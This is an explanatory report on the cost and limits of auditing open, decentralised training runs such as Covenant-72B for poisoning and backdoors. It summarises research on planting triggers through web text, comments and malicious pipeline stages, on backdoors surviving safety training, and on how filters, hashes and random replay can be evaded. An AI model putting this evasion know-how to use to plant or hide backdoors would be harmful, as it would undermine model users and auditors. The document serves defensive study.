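# Checking a model trained by strangers for poisoning, and what the check costs

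## What strangers contribute to a training run, and what an auditor has to show

A large language model is a program that continues text, and training one takes far more computing power than most people or universities own. Companies usually train them in data centres they control. A smaller number of projects pool machines from many owners over the internet. The organiser of a trusted network approves each participant beforehand, but an open network lets anyone with suitable hardware join, and its organiser may never learn who the contributors are. Any of them could try to plant harmful behaviour in the model. Before people rely on the model, an auditor has to check the contributions, the finished model or both, using computers the organiser trusts.

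According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest of these projects had used about a thousandth of the computation behind the biggest models of the day, but their scale had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. The main example from here on is Covenant-72B, a run that was open to anyone. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Covenant-72B* as the largest collaborative training run over the internet to date.

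### How many machines train one model

A model consists mostly of weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Covenant-72B has 72,747,327,488 of them, arranged in 80 layers. During training, the software feeds the model a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and measures how badly the model predicted each next token. That measure is the loss. The software then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. An optimiser moves all the weights a small step the other way:

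$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha\, g$$

Here θ is the weights, g is the gradient and α is the step size. Real optimisers also keep running averages of past gradients, but the principle is the same. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Lidin and colleagues published intermediate checkpoints as well as the final one, so an auditor can see the weights at some points during the run.

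There are two main ways to spread this work over many machines. In data parallelism, every contributor holds the whole model and trains it on different text. In the standard version, contributors exchange gradients after each batch, which is too slow over a home connection. Epoch AI calculated that a model with 671 billion weights would take about 5,000 years to train this way at a typical upload speed. Contributors therefore train alone for a while and send only the net change to the weights.

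In Covenant-72B, contributor r began round t with the shared weights θ⁽ᵗ⁾, ran 30 optimiser steps on its own share of the data, and subtracted the result from the starting point:

$$\Delta_r^{(t)} = \theta^{(t)} - \theta_r^{(t,30)}$$

This difference is a pseudo-gradient, because it plays the part of a gradient but covers several steps. Each contributor compressed it more than 146-fold, mainly by sending only the 64 largest values out of every 4,096, and carried part of the remainder over to later rounds. All copies of the model then applied the average of the R compressed updates that the round had accepted:

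$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} \widehat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$$

At 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, one such update combines 30 steps of training on about 11.8 million tokens. Anyone who inspects it can see the result of those steps but not the steps themselves. They also can't recompute the update exactly from the starting checkpoint and the data alone, because it depends on the remainder from earlier rounds and on the contributor's optimiser.

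Each round took 20 minutes of computation and about 70 seconds of communication. The organisers capped rounds at 20 contributors, and a mean of 16.9 took part, so one contributor typically accounted for about 6% of the average. Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which excludes hobbyists with a gaming card. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different participants over the whole run. They call this a lower bound because they counted identifiers on a blockchain, and an identifier can change hands. But one party can also hold several identifiers, as in a Sybil attack, where a single party poses as many, so the true number of people or firms could be below 70.

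The outsiders supplied only computation. The organisers chose the text, about 1.1 trillion tokens, tokenised it beforehand, hosted the files and assigned a portion to each contributor. Nearly all of it, 1.09 trillion tokens, was web text from DCLM, a public collection. A final phase of 14.2 billion tokens mixed instructions, synthetic web text, code and mathematics with some ordinary web text. The organisers also used a scoring system to choose which updates to include in the average. After the open run, they fine-tuned the model outside the network on another 14.8 billion tokens to make a chat version.

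The open run that produced Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model of similar size trained on nearly twice as much text. Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449*, an AI research newsletter, that the run used roughly 160 chips, while frontier models use tens or hundreds of thousands. An auditor of Covenant-72B is therefore checking a usable model that performs at about the level of a 2023 model.

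Pipeline parallelism splits the model itself, so each contributor holds only some of its layers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report an open run of this kind, Pluralis-8B. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines, most with consumer graphics cards, helped train a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. The organisers divided the model into seven stages, with several machines working in parallel on each. A coordinating program sends text to a machine in the first stage, which returns activations, the intermediate numbers that its layers compute from the text. The program passes these to a machine in the second stage, and so on until the last stage computes the loss. Gradients with respect to the activations then travel back along the same route, and each machine uses them to work out how to change its own layers.

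Outsiders could join only the middle stages of Pluralis-8B. The organisers ran the first and last stages, so no outsider running layers handled readable text or saw the model's final output. The organisers also had a limited view of contributors' work, because the gradients for the weights never left the contributor's machine. That machine sent out a stream of activations and, every 20 steps, a rotating 5% of the weights, which the organisers' machines averaged across the stage. A check built for Covenant-style updates would have to examine these activations and partial weights instead.

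### What an outsider can change

Strangers may supply documents, answers for reinforcement learning, updates, activations, or a complete, already fine-tuned model.

| The outsider supplies | The outsider has access to | An attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The text alone | The examples on which honest contributors then train |
| Updates | The whole model and a share of the data | Any weight, within the limits of one share of the average |
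| Activations and their gradients | A few layers, no readable text | Those layers directly, the other layers through the signals passed to them |
| Reinforcement-learning answers | A working copy of the model and the tasks | Which answers the training makes more likely |
| A fine-tuned model | Everything | Every weight, and the account of how it came about |

In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers to a task, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Producing the answers takes a lot of computation but little coordination, so it suits outsiders. Epoch AI gives the example of INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines generated answers to improve an existing model, QwQ-32B, and used four times as much computation as the machines that did the training. A contributor who only generates answers never submits a change to the weights. To do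 harm, they would have to submit answers that score well and also teach the model something unwanted. How hard that is depends largely on what the scoring program checks.

Much of the older research on attacks concerns corrupted updates in federated learning, an earlier form of shared training in which devices keep their data private and send in updates. According to *SENTINEL* (2026), machines in current pipeline systems exchange activations and activation gradients without verification, and a malicious machine can silently disrupt the training by corrupting them. In *Position* (2024), Lu, Dai and colleagues had already demonstrated a poisoning attack by a malicious pipeline stage and proposed a defence.

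### Sabotage, laziness and accidents

Suppose a publisher trains a cooking assistant on an open network, and one contributor wants it to recite a line of verse about the sea whenever a user mentions a blue teapot. The contributor might slip pages into the training data in which blue teapots and the verse appear together, or might tamper with an update. Both are poisoning, which means deliberately corrupting the data or the updates so that the model learns something its organiser did not intend. The hidden behaviour is a backdoor, and the words "blue teapot" are its trigger. The assistant gives good recipes as long as nobody types the trigger.

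A backdoor is hard to find by testing because there are so many possible triggers. Covenant-72B has a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens, which gives about 69 billion possible two-token triggers, and a trigger can be longer than that.

Poisoning can also be crude. A contributor who made every recipe far too salty would have poisoned the model without leaving a backdoor, and the first person to cook from it would notice. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) use "poisoning" only for this visible kind of damage and treat backdoors separately. The wider usage suits an auditor better, since the same tampering can produce either result. The difference in visibility still matters a lot because, as they point out, anyone who monitors the model's performance will easily notice an attack that damages it overall.

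A lazy contributor is a different problem from a saboteur. Covenant-72B rewarded its participants, so some had a reason to claim the reward without doing the work, for instance by submitting a copy of somebody else's update. Such a contributor isn't trying to harm the model and mostly wastes a place in the round. A saboteur may do all of the assigned work well but add something harmful to it. Testing whether an update improves the model's predictions is a reasonable defence against laziness but a much weaker one against sabotage, because a saboteur's update may improve them as much as anyone's.

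Contributions also go wrong by accident. In Pluralis-8B, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and a newcomer often started from weights that were already out of date. Avraham and colleagues made such machines catch up before their weights counted, and had any machine shut down if it failed two of its last three rounds of averaging. Rejection by a filter is also weak evidence of malice. In an average round of Covenant-72B, 24.4 participants submitted updates and 16.9 had theirs accepted, but the organisers had deliberately kept more participants active than there were places.

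### Four claims about a finished model

An auditor who calls a model "checked" might mean any of four things:

1. The training data are those that the organiser declared.
2. The training data are clean, meaning that nobody planted anything in them.
3. The contributors carried out the declared computation.
4. The finished model has no hidden behaviour.

People who use the model care mainly about hidden behaviour. Most of the available checks examine the data or the computation, and a few cases show that passing them doesn't rule out hidden behaviour.

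First, a model can be poisoned even when its training data are exactly as declared. An auditor can confirm that the data match the declaration by comparing digital fingerprints of the files, which should be fairly simple in a run like Covenant-72B, where the organisers host every file. But the text the organisers chose came from the web, where anyone can publish. If the teapot pages were online when somebody collected the text, they are part of the declared data, and the model may still recite its verse even though every fingerprint matches.

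Honest contributors who train on the teapot pages compute the correct updates, and those updates still put the backdoor in the model. An auditor who repeats their work gets the same updates, so the check doesn't reveal the backdoor.

Clean data are not enough either, because a backdoor can enter a model without passing through the data. Ersoy and colleagues split a language model with one billion weights into four stages and fine-tuned it on a public set of conversations about finance. Their attacker controlled the second stage and could neither read nor alter the training text. The loss on held-out text hardly changed, but when a harmful request contained the trigger, the share of safe replies fell from 80% to 6%. These figures do not carry over directly to Pluralis-8B, because the experiment used a small model and gave each stage to a single machine. In Pluralis-8B, several machines share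 a stage and average their weights, which would presumably dilute the effect of one attacker.

A training run can use the declared data, contain no poisoned data and compute every step correctly, and still produce a model with a backdoor if the backdoor was in the starting weights. In the same experiment, the researchers gave the attacked model a round of safety training to see whether it would remove the backdoor. Nobody tampered with that round, and it met all three conditions, but the trigger still worked on about 60% of harmful requests afterwards. The same gap exists wherever a project starts from someone else's model, as INTELLECT-2 did, because even a perfect record of the new training covers only what that training added.

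An audit can rule out more when a run starts from random weights. If an auditor could show that, at every step of such a run, the data contained no planted material and the computation was the declared one, a contributor would have little room to insert a backdoor. But showing that data contain no planted material takes far more than showing that they passed a filter, and the evidence would also have to cover every later stage. For the chat version of Covenant-72B, that includes the fine-tuning the organisers did on their own.

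A model can also be free of hidden behaviour when the claim about computation is false. If a contributor skipped half of the work in one round, for example, the model is probably no worse for it. Files and computations leave records that an auditor can compare with what the organiser declared. No such record exists for the absence of hidden behaviour, because that claim covers every input anyone might give the model.

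## Working out the cost of an audit before the run

An organiser can estimate most of the price of an audit before anyone joins the run. The estimate depends on the size of the model, the amount of text, the share of the work that trusted machines will repeat, and a guess about how a cheat would behave. Unsourced figures below are rough estimates, given with their assumptions.

### Repeating the training

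Passing one token through a model with N weights takes about 2N operations, because the machine multiplies by each weight once and adds the result to a running sum. Computing the gradients takes about 4N more. Training on D tokens therefore costs roughly

$$C_{\text{train}} = 6ND$$

Suppose the auditor replays a fraction q of the run, and m independent machines each repeat the same selection. The audit then costs

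$$C_{\text{audit}} = q\,m \times 6ND$$

If the organiser owns the auditing machine and trusts it, m is 1. It is higher if the organiser appoints a committee to avoid relying on a single auditor. If five auditors each replay 10% of the run, the audit costs half as much as training. If they each replay 20%, it costs as much as training.

That second case is the break-even point. Once q × m reaches 1, the trusted machines have done enough work to train the whole model themselves, so the open network has saved no computation. A model they had trained would also need no replay.

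The formula is only a guide, because an auditor also has to store, load and compare saved states. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measured 14.3% extra computation when a committee of five replayed 5% of a small fine-tuning job, less than the 25% the formula predicts. But the total rose to more than 16 times the cost of unaudited training when they kept evidence for every step instead of every 2,000th.

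To put this in dollars, an organiser needs to know what training costs. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), industry demonstrations of decentralised training don't typically report their total costs, but Lidin and colleagues give enough detail about Covenant-72B for an estimate. At 11.8 million tokens per update, 1.1 trillion tokens make about 93,000 accepted updates. Each occupied eight B200 chips for a little over 21 minutes, so the accepted work took about 263,000 chip-hours. If every rejected submission took as long, the total is about 380,000 chip-hours.

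Assuming a B200 rents for $4 an hour, the accepted work cost about $1.05 million, and all the submitted work cost about $1.5 million. Rental prices between $3 and $6 would give a range from about $0.8 million for the accepted work at the lowest price to $2.3 million for all the submitted work at the highest. The comparisons below use $1.05 million.

On these figures, replaying a tenth of Covenant-72B's training once would cost about $105,000. It would use about 14 chips for the whole run, which lasted about 81 days by the same arithmetic.

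The organiser's costs change if contributors donate their computing. *GPT@home*, a blog post by Gensyn, a company that builds networks for decentralised training, describes volunteer projects such as SETI@home, in which millions of people analysed radio signals on their own computers and bore all the costs. An organiser with such volunteers pays nothing for training and $105,000 for the audit, so validation costs the organiser more than training. But without the network, the organiser would have had to pay $1.05 million.

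To cover the cases in between, let r be the total paid to contributors, as a share of what the same run would cost on trusted machines. The network saves the organiser money when

$$r + q\,m < 1$$

If the computing is donated, r is zero and any audit below the break-even point leaves a saving. If contributors charge 60% of the trusted price, only 40% is left for the audit, and a committee of five can replay at most 8% of the run. If they charge the full price, nothing is left for an audit. The organiser would then need a non-financial reason to use an open network, such as being unable to rent 135 chips at once. The 14 chips that can replay a tenth of Covenant-72B in 81 days would need more than two years to train the model on their own.

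The number of auditors can also grow with the network. *DICE* (2026) describes a scaling problem in federated learning on a blockchain, where every validator has to check every update, so each validator's work grows in proportion to the number of contributors. A network with ten times as many contributors and ten times as many validators does a hundred times as much checking for ten times as much training. *DICE* proposes splitting the checks into smaller tasks and giving each validator only a few, which means fewer validators check each update.

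An audit also requires storage. To replay one Covenant-72B update exactly, an auditor needs the optimiser state and the remainder from earlier rounds, which together contain three numbers per weight. At four bytes each, that is about 0.9 terabytes for one update and about 80,000 terabytes for all 93,000. An organiser can avoid most of this by drawing the sample soon after each round, so that contributors can delete the states it doesn't request.

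### What a random sample catches

Suppose that the record of a run consists of K intervals, that someone tampered with b of them, and that the auditor replays n at random. There are C(K, n) ways to choose n intervals from K, and C(K − b, n) of those choices miss every bad one. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{K-b}{n}}{\binom{K}{n}}$$

For a run of 1,000 intervals, the formula gives these results:

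| Intervals tampered with | Chance of a catch, 1% replayed | Chance of a catch, 10% replayed | Share to replay for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 26% |
| 100 | 65% | over 99.9% | 3% |
| 500 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.5% |

Random sampling is far better at catching laziness than brief sabotage. If a contributor took part in every round of Covenant-72B and always submitted a fake, about 5,500 of the 93,000 accepted updates would be fake. Replaying 50 updates at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and would take about 0.05% of the compute used for training. If a saboteur tampered with only one update, the same 50 replays would have a 0.05% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to replay 95% of the updates.

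A lazy contributor has to skip many rounds to save much money, since skipping one in 5,500 saves almost nothing, and each skipped round is another chance to be caught. A saboteur needs only enough tampered updates to plant the backdoor. If one update is enough and its effect survives later training, replaying a sample of the run is a poor defence. If the saboteur needs a hundred, replaying 3% of the run gives the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one.

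The formula assumes that a cheat can't tell which intervals the auditor will choose. To ensure this, Su and colleagues use randomness that nobody could have known beforehand to draw the sample, and they draw it only after the provider (the outside firm that does the training) has published fingerprints of the saved states. The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises tampering whenever they replay a tampered interval. If a replay exposes it only half the time, the chance of catching a single bad interval in a 10% audit falls to 5%.

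Su and colleagues use the same formula to work out how often an audit rejects an honest provider because of small numerical differences between chips. If one of an honest provider's 1,000 intervals would fail the comparison, an audit of 10% of them has a 10% chance of checking it. Auditing a larger sample catches more cheats but also rejects more honest providers, unless honest work almost never fails the comparison.

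Choosing intervals that look suspicious might work better than choosing at random. Navarro, Standing and colleagues, in *Ensuring Trustworthy Neural Network Training via Blockchain*, propose an algorithm that selects for retraining the intervals in which the weights changed by an unusual amount. This saves work if tampering causes such changes. But a saboteur who knows the rule may be able to keep the changes within the normal range, and the auditor would then never retrain the tampered interval. It seems safer to spend at least part of the budget on a random sample.

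If two parties disagree about a result, they can settle the dispute with the search described in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, which repeatedly halves the disputed stretch of training until it reaches the step where their records diverged. For 2,000 steps, this takes only about 11 comparisons. The search doesn't reduce the work of discovering cheating, because somebody must already have replayed the stretch to have anything to dispute.

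### Making cheating unprofitable

An audit that misses most cheats can still deter them if the penalty is large enough. Let R be the payment for an honest job, W the cost of doing it, and S the stake a contributor loses if caught. A cheat saves c on the work and has an outside gain G, such as a bribe or the value of controlling the finished model. The auditor catches the cheat with probability P.

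An honest contributor earns R − W. A cheat can expect

$$(1-P)R - PS - (W-c) + G$$

Honest work pays better when

$$P\,(S+R) > c + G$$

In words, the chance of being caught, multiplied by the stake and the lost payment, must exceed the work saved plus the outside gain.

Suppose a contributor gets $50,000 for work that costs $40,000. A lazy contributor who fakes everything saves $40,000 but has a 95% chance of losing the payment. The expected loss is $47,500, so cheating loses money even without a stake. A saboteur who does all the work and tampers with one interval saves nothing, but might expect an outside gain of $1 million. A 10% audit catches this saboteur one time in ten, so the stake and payment together would have to exceed $10 million to deter the sabotage, which means a stake of about 200 times the payment.

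The organiser can't tell who the saboteur is, so every honest contributor would have to put down the same stake. With a $50,000 stake, the audit deters a saboteur only if the outside gain is below $10,000.

Su and colleagues use a version of this condition that assumes a cheat receives the outside gain only if the audit fails to catch them, which slightly favours the organiser. They also subtract the false alarm rate from the chance of detection, since a penalty that often falls on honest people gives them less reason to be honest. Neither change helps much against a saboteur who is unlikely to be caught. If the $1 million depends on escaping detection, the stake in the example falls from $9.95 million to $8.95 million, ignoring false alarms.

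In their worked example, a fine-tuning job on part of a model with four billion weights, they calculate a required deposit of about $2,436 if the committee audits 1% of the run, $493 at 5% and $256 at 10%. Because the deposit falls almost in proportion as the audit grows, a provider who tampers with one interval can expect to lose about $25 of it in all three cases, plus a small share of the payment. That may be enough to discourage skimping on a small job, but it would matter little to someone who expects to profit from a backdoor.

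The condition does include private gain, under the stated assumptions that participants are economically rational and a majority of the committee is honest. But an organiser has to choose the stake without knowing the gain, and an attacker may also want something that has no price. Gensyn mentions that people cheated even on SETI@home, a purely volunteer project.

Stakes also keep people out, which is one of EXO Labs' objections to them in its blog post *Edge-Verified Machine Learning*. The company wants to pool ordinary devices for training, and it proposes using the secure hardware in phones and laptops instead of stakes, with random spot checks and a permanent ban for any device that submits false results. It estimates the extra cost at 5%, assuming that breaking into a device costs $2,000. Like a stake, that $2,000 should deter someone who wants to collect small rewards for work they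 didn't do, but a saboteur who needs to succeed only once might pay it and accept the ban. EXO Labs itself says the method doesn't suit very high-stakes uses.

Auditors respond to money as well. EXO Labs describes schemes that accept every result unless a validator challenges it, and that reward validators only for exposing fraud. If everyone is honest, the validators earn nothing and have no reason to keep checking. Once they stop, cheating becomes profitable again. EXO Labs concludes that some fraud will inevitably go undetected in these schemes. An organiser can avoid this by paying auditors a fixed fee for randomly assigned checks, but must then pay them even when nobody cheats.

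### Reading the training data

Replay doesn't reveal anything about poisoned text, so an auditor has to price the reading of the data separately. A model with M weights needs about 2M operations to read one token. Training costs 6N operations on the same token, so one reading of all the data costs

$$\frac{2MD}{6ND} = \frac{M}{3N}$$

as a share of training. A reader as large as the model in training adds a third to the bill. For Covenant-72B, a reader with eight billion weights would add 3.7%, or about $39,000. A reader that uses a trillion weights for every token would cost 4.6 times as much as the training. The two costs are equal when the reader has three times as many weights as the model, which here means about 218 billion.

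Asking the reader several questions about each document can multiply the cost if every question requires another pass. But a project that trains several times on the same text needs to read it only once, and other projects that use DCLM, the main source of text for Covenant-72B, could share the cost of reading it. These costs cover only the reading, and a model may read a poisoned page without detecting the poison.

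Human readers would cost far more than GPUs. If four tokens make three words and a person reads 250 words a minute, one person gets through 20,000 tokens an hour. Reading 1.1 trillion tokens would then take 55 million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 27,500 people. At $15 an hour, that would cost $825 million, nearly 800 times the estimated GPU bill. The price of chips hardly affects this comparison, because even if the GPU bill were $2.3 million, the readers would have to work for about four cents an hour to match it.

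Reading a sample doesn't help much either. If the organiser spent a tenth of the GPU bill on readers, they could cover about 0.013% of the text. If an attacker had planted 500 pages about blue teapots, the readers would have roughly a 6% chance of seeing even one, and they would still have to notice that something was wrong with it.

Human review can be affordable if a model is used to select the text. If a model with eight billion weights processed all the text and flagged one token in 100,000, people would have 11 million tokens to check. Their review would take 550 hours and cost about $8,250. They would not see any poison that the model failed to flag.

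### When checking costs more than training

EXO Labs comes close to claiming that every kind of validation costs more than training, though no author named here goes that far. In its discussion of existing ways to check computation, having three strangers repeat each calculation and accepting the majority result triples the computing bill, and any two of them can still collude to poison the result. Cryptographic proofs avoid the repetition but, by its account, often cost over 1,000 times as much as the computation. EXO Labs calls even a tenfold overhead "extremely costly", because training a model can already cost millions of dollars. It is promoting its own alternative, so it has an interest in making the others look impractical.

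*Verde* (2025) estimates that proving a program ran correctly takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as running it. *Game of Coding* (2026) says only that a proof can take more computing than the computation itself, even when the computation is of moderate size. One difficulty is that neural networks use floating-point numbers and nonlinear functions, which proof systems can't represent efficiently.

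These arguments concern checks that cover every computation. The price depends a lot on the method:

| Check | Cost as a multiple of training | When it exceeds the cost of training |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted machines replay part of the run | q × m | When q × m is above 1 |
| A group of k strangers does all the work separately | k − 1 on top of the original work | With more than two strangers |
| Contributors prove every step | Over 1,000 by EXO Labs' account, at least 10,000 by *Verde*'s | In any run at these prices |
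| A model reads all the text once | M/(3N) | When the reader has over three times as many weights |
| People read all the text of Covenant-72B | Nearly 800 at the assumed prices | At any wage above a few cents an hour |

So the claim is true if the organiser wants a proof for every step or wants people to read all the text. It is also true if a committee must find a single tampered interval with near certainty, since two auditors who each replay 95% of a run together do 1.9 times the work of training it. In a narrower sense, it is true whenever contributors donate their computing and the organiser counts only its own spending.

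An organiser who mainly wants to catch contributors who cheat often can replay just a small share of the updates. For Covenant-72B, one trusted machine could replay 3% of them, a model with eight billion weights could read the training text, and people could check the passages it flagged. These checks would cost about 7.5% as much as training, before storage and other overheads. Replaying 3% of the updates would give the auditor a 95% chance of catching someone who had tampered with a hundred updates, but only a 3% chance of catching someone who had tampered with one.

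## Checking the training data

Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get a document into a language model's training data. How closely an auditor has to look depends on how many documents an attacker needs to plant. Researchers used to express that number as a share of the data, often 0.1%, which made large datasets look safe. For Covenant-72B, that share would be 1.1 billion tokens, and an attacker would struggle to place that much text.

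### How many poisoned documents are enough

The evidence against measuring poison as a share of the training data comes mainly from experiments on pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular trigger. They repeated each combination of settings three times.

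The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a working attack, and the rise exceeded 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. That model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models, but the extra text gave no visible protection. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, offsetting the dilution.

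They found the same pattern when they resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo over the same range of dataset sizes, the language switch worked more than 80% of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples.

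Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, didn't establish whether the backdoors survive realistic later training, and left open whether complicated behaviours need more poison. In their small tests, further training reduced the German backdoor to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-weight model. But that training consisted of German questions with English answers, and an organiser facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't know what to correct.

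Teaching a model to take a harmful action seems to require far more poison than teaching it to produce gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to four billion weights on poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that issue commands on a user's computer. The poison was meant to make the agents download and run an attacker's program. With 250 poisoned documents, none of the finished agents did so, although each of these experiments was run only once. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest agent did so on 1.4% of the requests that contained the trigger, a rare string of characters. When poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about half a million documents, and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the figure rose to 92.7%. These figures count a request if any of 32 attempts succeeded. In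 the 92.7% case, a single attempt succeeded about half the time.

Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that harder tasks require more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times to send a user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached a chosen year. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up almost half of the data, and it took about 1,000 for most runs to succeed. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes triggers that require several strings to appear together. Even with 10,000 poisoned examples, some runs failed when the trigger had nine strings, and most failed when it had ten.

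The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a crude backdoor in a model that has only been pretrained. An attacker who wants an agent to do something harmful after further training may need thousands or hundreds of thousands of poisoned documents. Even half a million would be only about one in 2,000 of Covenant-72B's documents, assuming 1,000 tokens per document.

### What a fingerprint of the data proves

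The simplest check is for the organiser to freeze the dataset before the run and publish a hash of every file. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. Contributors hash the files they receive and compare the results with the published values. At four bytes per token, Covenant-72B's training text takes up 4.4 terabytes, which a single processor core could hash in about 75 minutes at a gigabyte per second.

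The organiser can also hash every document separately, then keep hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left. Publishing that hash commits the organiser to the whole collection. Proving that a document belongs to a collection of 260 million takes 28 further hashes, so a contributor can check a small portion without downloading the rest.

Hashes would have stopped the best-known demonstration of web poisoning. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images, for $60. Its publishers distributed a list of web addresses instead of the images, and some of the domains had since expired. Whoever bought those domains could decide what later users downloaded. With a hash of each original image, users could have rejected the replacements, but they would also have rejected images that a website had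 only resized.

That weakness matters less for a run like Covenant-72B, whose organisers distribute the text itself. But the estimate looks more worrying than it did in 2023, because Souly and colleagues have since planted a backdoor in language models with 250 documents, far fewer than the 40,000 images that make up 0.01% of LAION-400M.

Carlini and colleagues also looked at Wikipedia, which many projects download as a snapshot of all articles at one moment. They argued, according to Souly and colleagues, that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. A hash can't reveal an edit made just before the snapshot, because the edit is already in the file when the publisher hashes it. A matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the file since then.

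The hash is still useful for narrowing the list of suspects. If the organiser publishes it before opening the network, a contributor who joins later can't swap the files unnoticed, so they must have planted any poison in them earlier. If someone discovers a poisoned document years later, they can also use the hashes to find out which models had it in their data. The hashes can't protect data created after the run begins, such as the answers that contributors generate for reinforcement learning.

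### Tracing sources and removing duplicates

A record of where each document came from gives the auditor more evidence. It needs to include at least the web address and collection date, and ideally it also separates what the page's owner wrote from what visitors added.

The last distinction matters because of comment sections. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training data. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public archive behind most large text collections, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced existing comments with planted text in their own copies of the pages. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of these comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained them passed the filters for Dolma 3, a public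 text collection. Multiplying these rates gives an inclusion probability of about 0.13%.

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the data would therefore have to target about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. But their comparison with the 250-document result of Souly and colleagues favors the attacker, because the comments averaged 37.5 words while the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Sites may also block automated posting in ways that don't show up in an archived page.

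Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing successive copies of a page to find recent additions. Removing comments should sacrifice little data, since so few of the pages have any. But an attacker can still write a whole page, and a record of the page's source helps only if somebody has a reason to distrust that source. The record becomes more useful once an auditor has found one poisoned document, because the auditor then knows to check other pages from the same site or contributor.

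Removing duplicates takes little computing and doesn't require guessing what an attacker wants. If the 500 pages about blue teapots are copies of one another, only one will remain, and current evidence suggests that one is far too few to plant even a simple backdoor. Software can also find near-copies by comparing short runs of words. But when Graf and colleagues added a filter for duplicate documents, it didn't affect whether their planted comments survived. A comment is a small part of a page, so two different articles with the same comment are still different documents. Hu and colleagues used a language model to write poisoned documents on thousands of topics and in dozens of styles, and such variety should also defeat a search for copies.

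### Filtering one document at a time

Makers of large text collections already discard most of what they download, but mainly because it is badly written, repetitive or in the wrong language. These filters are not good at removing poison. In the comment study, 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments survived, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rates, so the filters would have removed most of the poisoned pages anyway.

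Filters can also target particular content. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-stage filter that used less than 1% as much computing as the training that followed, but discarded many harmless documents. Such filtering has reduced what models know about biological weapons, a subject with a recognisable vocabulary, but poison may have no such vocabulary. Hu and colleagues' most effective poisoned documents read like ordinary technical writing. With the file-path trigger, they gave the attacker a 92.7% success rate, compared with 3.2% for poison written as chat transcripts, which would be easier to filter.

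A language model can read each document and flag anything suspicious, at a price that depends on the model's size. Recent results on fine-tuning data are poor. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of several anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on data with about 2% of the examples poisoned. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, and the best found 40%. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that a perplexity filter for poisoned reasoning examples did worse than chance. At one cut-off, it removed 15% of the poisoned examples and 18% of the clean ones.

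These filters fail partly because a poisoned example can be harmless on its own. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made fine-tuning data that gave models a preference for a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, even after removing every example in which their filters found a reference to it. They then gave the defender unrealistic advantages, including telling a language-model judge exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. They also had another model rewrite every answer, and trained a classifier on examples already labelled as poisoned or clean. The classifier chose correctly among five categories only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. None of the 11 defences they tried reliably stopped the attack, although the strongest ones stopped reconstructions of older attacks.

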